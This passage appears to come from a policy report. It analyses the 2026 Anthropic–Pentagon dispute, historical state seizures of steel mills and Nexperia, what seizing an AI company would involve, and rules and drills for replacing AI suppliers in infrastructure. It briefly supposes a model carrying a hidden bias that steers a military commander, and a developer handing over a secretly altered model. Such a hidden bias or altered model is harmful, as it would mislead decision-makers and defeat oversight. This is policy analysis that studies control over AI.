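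Parts of the government also kept using Anthropic's products. After Lin's March order, government employees and contractors could use Claude again, according to China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026), though the D.C. Circuit's April decision left defence work excluded. April news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to use Mythos. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, and its use of Mythos suggests that officials wanted the best model for the job even from a company they had called a threat, and that they had no equal substitute.

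### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting a veto over military operations. A company should not have such a veto, because voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but they cannot vote out Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei did not dispute this, and wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

The best evidence for Hegseth's charge is Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting. He said Anthropic's leaders told him that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. A commander facing an incoming missile should not have to call a company in San Francisco. But Lin found no sign that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond its usage policy. As Michael describes it, the call would have loosened a limit that otherwise applied without exception.

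Almost everyone accepts that a supplier may refuse to sell. Thayer (2026), who sides with the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company selling a critical product while keeping control over its lawful uses. Lin said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The hard questions are therefore whether a company may attach conditions to a sale, and what the government may do to the company besides buying from someone else.

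Software contracts ordinarily come with conditions, and a customer who dislikes them can negotiate or leave. The Pentagon's better argument is that conditions are dangerous when nobody can tell in advance how they apply. Whether a search through phone records counts as mass surveillance may depend on how many records it covers and whose they are, and an analyst should not have to guess the supplier's view. But clearer terms would solve much of the problem, and the two sides were exchanging drafts of such terms when Hegseth acted.

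The argument for Anthropic that matters most to other people is that firms may keep quiet if they see the government ruin a company for rejecting its terms. At one hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether it would be unconstitutional to cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer would not say yes or no.

This worry crosses party lines. *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), from the civil liberties group EFF, raises it, and *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, in the conservative National Review, calls the designation bullying. Former judges, retired officers and employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in the D.C. case, as did Dwarkesh Patel, whose essay on AI workforces grew out of the dispute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department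 of War* includes one outside brief supporting the Pentagon, from Thayer.

The narrow exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld is easier to defend than the wider bans, since a customer may bar contractors from using a product on work done for it. The Pentagon could probably have achieved most of this by ending its agreement with Anthropic and writing new rules into its contracts, without calling an American company a risk to national security.

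### How much power the limits gave Anthropic

Anthropic had very little power to stop the military from using the copies of Claude it already had. Replacing Claude took months, but waiting did the Pentagon almost no harm because the old model kept working, so it could hold out for as long as it liked. Anthropic could have refused to supply newer models, which would have mattered after a year or two, but by then the Pentagon would have had time to switch.

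Training the model gave Anthropic limited power to direct the military. A trained refusal, a little like the setting on a protection relay, can take an option away from a commander but cannot make him take any particular action. A hidden bias in the model's advice could steer him toward one, but nobody has found such a bias in Claude Gov.

Anthropic had some bargaining power because the Pentagon liked its product. Michael wrote on 4 March that his side had made significant concessions. But the Pentagon is not known to have changed its policy on surveillance or autonomous weapons because of the dispute, and Anthropic kept both its limits.

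Anthropic could not stop the designation by itself either, and had to rely on the courts. It told Lin that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. The dispute had not crippled the company by September, when its reported valuation had passed $900 billion. But Lin had suspended the harshest measures within a month, and nobody knows how the company would have fared had they stayed in force.

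The Pentagon's position would be weaker if its other suppliers had insisted on the same limits. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. If every supplier had insisted on the limits, he could have replaced Claude only with a less capable model or one the government trained itself, and the suppliers together would have come close to setting military policy on those two subjects.

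Where the model ran also mattered a lot. The Pentagon has its own secure systems and testers, and contractors who can host a model for it. A tax office that rents a model on the developer's servers has none of these, and there the developer could do what Michael feared.

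## What states can do to operators: rules, seizure and replacement

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with an emergency law in February 2026 but never used it. Other governments have gone further and taken control of companies they considered essential, including American steel mills in 1952, and a British steelworks and a Dutch chipmaker in 2025. The companies they took over did not supply AI or run critical infrastructure in the narrow sense, but they are still a good test of the common reply that a state can always take control back.

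### American steel in 1952

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, a few hours before a planned national strike. The seizure changed very little inside the mills, and the government could keep them running only because the people who already ran them cooperated. In the order, which is printed with the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Truman told the companies' managers to carry on as usual. The secretary made each company's president an operating manager for the United States. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The workers were content to stay because a government board had backed much of their pay claim.

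The government lost the mills in court 55 days later. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to seize property had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power. Two laws did allow seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. It called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had also considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle strikes. After the ruling, the workers walked out. The dispute led to 53 days of strikes in all and ended on roughly the terms the union had proposed four months earlier.

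The ruling limits presidents more than the state, since Black had no doubt that Congress could authorise such a seizure. Later courts have relied heavily on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, which sorts disputes between president and Congress into three categories, as the National Constitution Center's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains. A president's power is greatest with Congress's approval, least against its will, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. A president who wanted to seize an AI company would therefore need a law that allowed it. The Defense Production Act no longer does, because Congress let its seizure powers lapse in 1953.

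A court might also rule too late to undo a seizure. The Supreme Court's 1952 ruling returned the steel mills to their owners after the government had held them for 55 days. A government that held an AI company for that long could copy its models, and no court could reliably recover every copy.

### British Steel

The Chinese company Jingye owned Britain's last working blast furnaces, in Scunthorpe, and in 2025 it was preparing to close them. A blast furnace that goes cold is very hard to restart, so Parliament met on Saturday 12 April and passed an emergency law that day.

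The UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* lets a minister order a steel company to keep using its equipment. If the company disobeys, or the minister thinks it might, the minister may do anything the company could do to keep the equipment running. This includes entering the site by force, appointing directors, signing contracts and paying staff. Anyone on the site must help when asked, and can go to prison for up to two years for refusing without a reasonable excuse. The government can then charge the company for its costs. The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* objects that ministers can use much of this power without parliamentary scrutiny.

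The law kept the furnaces lit. About 4,000 people would have lost their jobs if the works had closed, so the staff had a strong reason to help. The government could buy coal and iron ore on the open market, and the furnaces did not depend on a computer in China. The works could run without Jingye's management almost immediately, which is the best evidence here for the view that states can take control back.

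By mid-June 2026 the government had spent £555 million on British Steel's wages and raw materials, about £1.3 million a day, and the total could reach £1.5 billion by 2028. These figures come from *Find a credible plan for British Steel, ministers told*, a Formosa Deportiva press report on the findings of Parliament's public accounts committee. The committee complained that ministers could not say what business model would let the company cover its costs.

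In July 2026 the government went from directing the company to owning it, under the UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* (2026). Hansard's *British Steel* (2026) records a minister apologising to the Commons because the transfer had taken effect before Parliament saw the regulations. He said it had to happen outside working hours to keep the works running. In the same debate an MP pointed out that "owning a steel company is not the same as having steel capability", since British engineering firms still could not buy British-made steel in some specialist grades.

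The minister said an independent valuer would decide what compensation Jingye was due, and that the amount could be zero. Jingye demanded prompt and full payment (Jingye Steel, 2026) and has begun a formal claim under an international treaty. So far the dispute has not interrupted production, because the plant, the workers and the police are all in England.

### Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips used in nearly every car and electronic device. It is based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Its factories in Hamburg and Manchester made wafers, the silicon discs that hold many unfinished chips. A plant in Dongguan, in southern China, assembled and tested the chips and accounted for about 70% of Nexperia's shipments at the time, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

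On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), the order let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Europe's supply. The government said that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who founded Wingtech, was improperly moving money, technology and knowledge to a foreign company. On 7 October the Enterprise Chamber, a commercial court in Amsterdam, suspended Zhang and put almost all of Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator. Members of Nexperia's board had brought the case, and the government says it played no part in it.

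The minister could now veto Nexperia's decisions, and a court-appointed administrator held the shareholders' votes. But China had blocked exports of Nexperia's finished chips on 4 October, as Just Auto's *Dutch government lifts controls on Nexperia* reports. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks, and Honda had to stop making some models, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

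The Chinese subsidiaries also stopped taking orders from Nijmegen. In Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), headquarters accused them of refusing to pay for wafers, opening their own bank accounts and taking the company seals. A contract in China normally needs the company's seal, so whoever holds the seal can sign for the company. Neither side could use its part of the production line without the other's. Headquarters stopped sending wafers directly to Dongguan, and the Chinese side blamed the shortage on that decision.

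On 19 November, seven weeks after invoking the act, Karremans suspended his order. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) attributes this to constructive talks and steps China had taken to allow chip exports again. Idle car factories very probably influenced the decision too. China seems to have won a partial concession through its power to stop chip exports, but the court's measures stayed in force and Wingtech did not get its company back.

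### Why control in Nijmegen did not reach Dongguan

The Dutch authorities could decide under Dutch law who was chief executive of Nexperia, but they could not make a factory manager in China obey him. The staff in Dongguan could run the plant without Dutch help as long as they had wafers, and only Chinese police could compel them. China could also stop the goods at the border without owning any shares in the company. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Dutch side had formal authority over the whole company but real authority only over its European half.

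A year later the company has in effect split in two. The Chinese side began looking for local wafers in late 2025 and started trial production in July and August 2026. In November its chief executive said it had a local supply chain from design to manufacturing, although it was still moving existing products over (ABC Color, *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos*, 2026). Headquarters is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. The Chinese side therefore needed a little over a year to replace the European wafers, and its chips are far simpler than those used in AI.

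Nexperia is also suing Wingtech and others for $2 billion, alleging that they built a rival supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to drop two claims in a Chinese court and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Wingtech says the fines could reach €300 million (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). The court-appointed officials are now sounding out new investors. Wingtech will appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*). It is probably right about China, where the Dongguan plant is located.

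### What a state would seize in an AI company

No government has seized a leading AI company. The table is inferred from how these companies work. It separates the company's home government from a foreign government whose ministries only use the model.

| What the state needs | What the home government could get | What a foreign customer's government could get |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A working copy, if it acts before anyone deletes or locks the files | Only copies stored in its territory, which may be encrypted |
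| Computing power | Data centres, many of which belong to cloud companies | Local data centres, if local people can run them |
| Staff | Most of the engineers, who may resign | A sales office and perhaps a few engineers |
| Updates | New versions, for as long as enough engineers stay | None |
| Customers abroad | Their contracts, until they leave or their governments object | Not applicable |

The weights would be the easiest thing for a state to take, since copying them might require only hours, but they would also be the easiest to lose. The British government could debate its steel law in public for most of a day because a blast furnace cannot be deleted. An AI company with the same warning could destroy the keys to its files or, worse, hand over a model that it had secretly altered.

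Seizing an AI developer would also involve the companies that supply its computing power. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that AI developers are bound by contracts for cloud services, chips and electricity, and that control over models may be divided between developers, cloud hosts and governments. If officials took over a developer while its cloud host went to court, they might own a model they could not run at the scale its users needed.

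The staff would be an even harder problem. Steelworkers in Scunthorpe wanted their employer to survive and had few similar jobs nearby. Leading AI researchers could get an offer from another company within days, perhaps in another country. A law like Britain's could require staff on the site to hand over passwords, but it would do little to make them invent next year's model.

Most governments are in the position shown in the last column. If Portugal depended on an American model hosted in Virginia, it could pass any law it liked, but it could seize only an office in Lisbon. Nexperia at least had its headquarters and two wafer factories in Europe. The claim that states can always take control back is therefore fairly convincing for the United States and China, but much weaker for countries that rent AI from them.

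### For and against nationalisation

Nationalisation has become a serious subject in Washington. The Cairo Review cites a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In June 2026 President Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading AI companies, and his administration had already bought part of the chipmaker Intel.

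The case for public control is that some models are too dangerous to release like ordinary products. Anthropic accepted much of this argument when it held back Mythos and chose who could use it. If somebody has to make that choice, the argument goes, it should be a government, because voters can at least remove it. An army that relies on a model for targeting or cyber operations will also want to be certain that nobody can withhold the next version.

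However, a direct takeover would raise compensation, patent and constitutional questions that courts could take years to settle. According to the Cairo Review, the Chinese state could seize a company more easily but has so far preferred to steer private ones. A nationalised laboratory that lost its best researchers and answered to officials might fall behind, even with all the chips it needed. American government control could also drive foreign customers to Chinese open-weight models.

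Davidson and his co-authors see a danger in a president having AI that is personally loyal to them, which is another reason for caution. If public ownership is meant to keep AI under democratic control, the company needs a supervisor other than the president, such as a board that the president cannot dismiss.

The Cairo Review expects the United States to increase its control gradually but stop short of ownership. The government would start with reports and tests, then require permission for some releases, and later get priority access to models and computing power. It would take over only in a crisis or if these measures failed. An executive order of June 2026 is still an early step. It lets developers show the government new models for 30 days before release, but doesn't require them to do so or to get a licence.

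This forecast seems right for a country with several leading companies of its own. Ownership would settle who had the legal right to decide, but it would do little to shorten replacement time. Immediately after a takeover, a ministry would still depend on the same model, the same data centres and mostly the same engineers. It could be worse off if the state merged the companies, because it would lose the competitors it could have switched to.

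### Rules that apply before a dispute

A government that prepares for losing a supplier may never have to seize one. It can prepare by shortening the time needed to replace the supplier, or by making sure that people can run the service without AI. The main rules for AI in infrastructure do rather little to support either approach.

The European Union's AI Act covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers must assess the risks, document and test the system, and design it so that it keeps records and a person can override or stop it. A company using the system must keep those records for at least six months and have trained people oversee it. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

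The requirement for a stop control is useful because it lets the infrastructure company's own staff stop the AI. But the Act does not require that anyone be able to run the plant once the AI has stopped. Nor does it require a second supplier or a plan for leaving the first, as DORA does for banks. Its scope is also narrow. The Act's preamble explains that a safety component protects the infrastructure but is not needed for it to function, and gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure. Software that schedules a town's pumps may therefore escape the duties, even though losing it would probably disrupt the town more.

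Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, mainly restrains government. The state may restrict the private use of computers only when demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. An earlier version of the bill would also have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to switch it off and return to human control within a reasonable time. The final law requires only a reasonable risk management policy based on a recognised standard, which is close to pure paperwork, and the company may write the policy after the AI is already in use. The act's limits on government might even make it harder for Montana to impose a stricter rule, though a court would probably accept that keeping the water running is a compelling interest.

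The guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 addresses the problem more directly. It advises owners to keep people responsible for safety decisions, build in fail-safes against AI errors, and include AI failures in their emergency plans. It also warns that staff could lose the manual skills needed to run a plant by hand. A waterworks that followed this advice would cope much better without its AI supplier.

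But the guidance is voluntary, and practising manual operation costs money every month while the benefit may not arrive for ten years. A company that competes on price has a reason to skip it. Regulators could make practice a condition of the licence, as aviation authorities do when they require airline pilots to rehearse engine failures in a simulator.

### Designating AI as critical infrastructure

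Some American groups want the government to recognise AI as critical infrastructure. In *The Invisible Backbone*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, asks the president to designate an AI sector made up of model developers, data centres, chipmakers and the platforms that deliver AI services. One agency would then take the lead, deciding which companies belong to the sector and sharing information about threats. The group argues that the designation matters because a flaw in one widely used model can spread to every product built on it.

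Shared warnings could help a hospital find out sooner that its model was faulty, but the hospital would still need another model. The paper separately proposes that Congress grant the power to set minimum security standards, which suggests that designation would not be enough. Similarly, Britain's designation of data centres in September 2024 gave them a dedicated team of officials and help in emergencies, but did not require them to keep a backup for their customers.

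The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) proposes designating only AI data centres as a seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. It also proposes federal security standards and much more spare computing power, at a cost of at least $500 billion beyond current plans by 2030. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, in what the paper calls the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres able to run AI.

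Spare data centres would greatly shorten replacement time after an attack like that, but they would not help if the developer withdrew its model, because they would have no model to run. A government could guard against withdrawal cheaply by requiring suppliers of essential services to deposit a copy of the weights with a third party, who would release it if the supplier stopped serving the customer. Companies already make such arrangements for ordinary software. Developers would resist, since they could lose their lead if a copy were stolen, and a dangerous model could end up in the wrong hands. The requirement might therefore be realistic only for older or smaller models.

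The Mercatus Center doubts that the American system of critical infrastructure sectors can support binding rules, because its designers wanted a way to share information and so defined the sectors broadly. A law meant for a few vital systems could therefore also apply to ride-hailing apps. The center prefers an idea from a 2020 congressional commission, a short list of systemically important assets chosen by strict criteria. A short list would also suit rules on replacement, since a government can rehearse the loss of twenty services but not twenty thousand.

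### Manual operation in practice

Most of the evidence that people can take over by hand comes from cyberattacks. In December 2015 hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. In November 2023 hackers linked to Iran broke into a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The American Security Project notes that the utility had to operate the system by hand and that residents still had water.

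In both cases the software was conventional and the staff remembered how to work without it. Ukraine's distributors also had equipment old enough to have working manual switches. A utility that had let AI run its network for ten years might not have those switches, or staff who could run the network by hand.

Drills have tested responses to attacks on the power grid, but on the assumption that the power companies' suppliers want to help. Every two years NERC runs an exercise called GridEx in which power companies and officials respond to a simulated attack. They practise decisions and communication, but do not switch off real equipment. In 2018 the American defence research agency DARPA had engineers restart a small, real grid on Plum Island, off New York, while a team of attackers interfered.

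No government appears to have published the results of a drill in which a utility or ministry worked for weeks without its AI supplier. Such a drill would measure replacement time directly, and the first could be as small as one office switching off its model for a day. If the office coped well, the government would have reason to publish the result, because the supplier would then expect to gain less by threatening to cut off service. After a bad result, the government would prefer to keep quiet while it fixed the problem.
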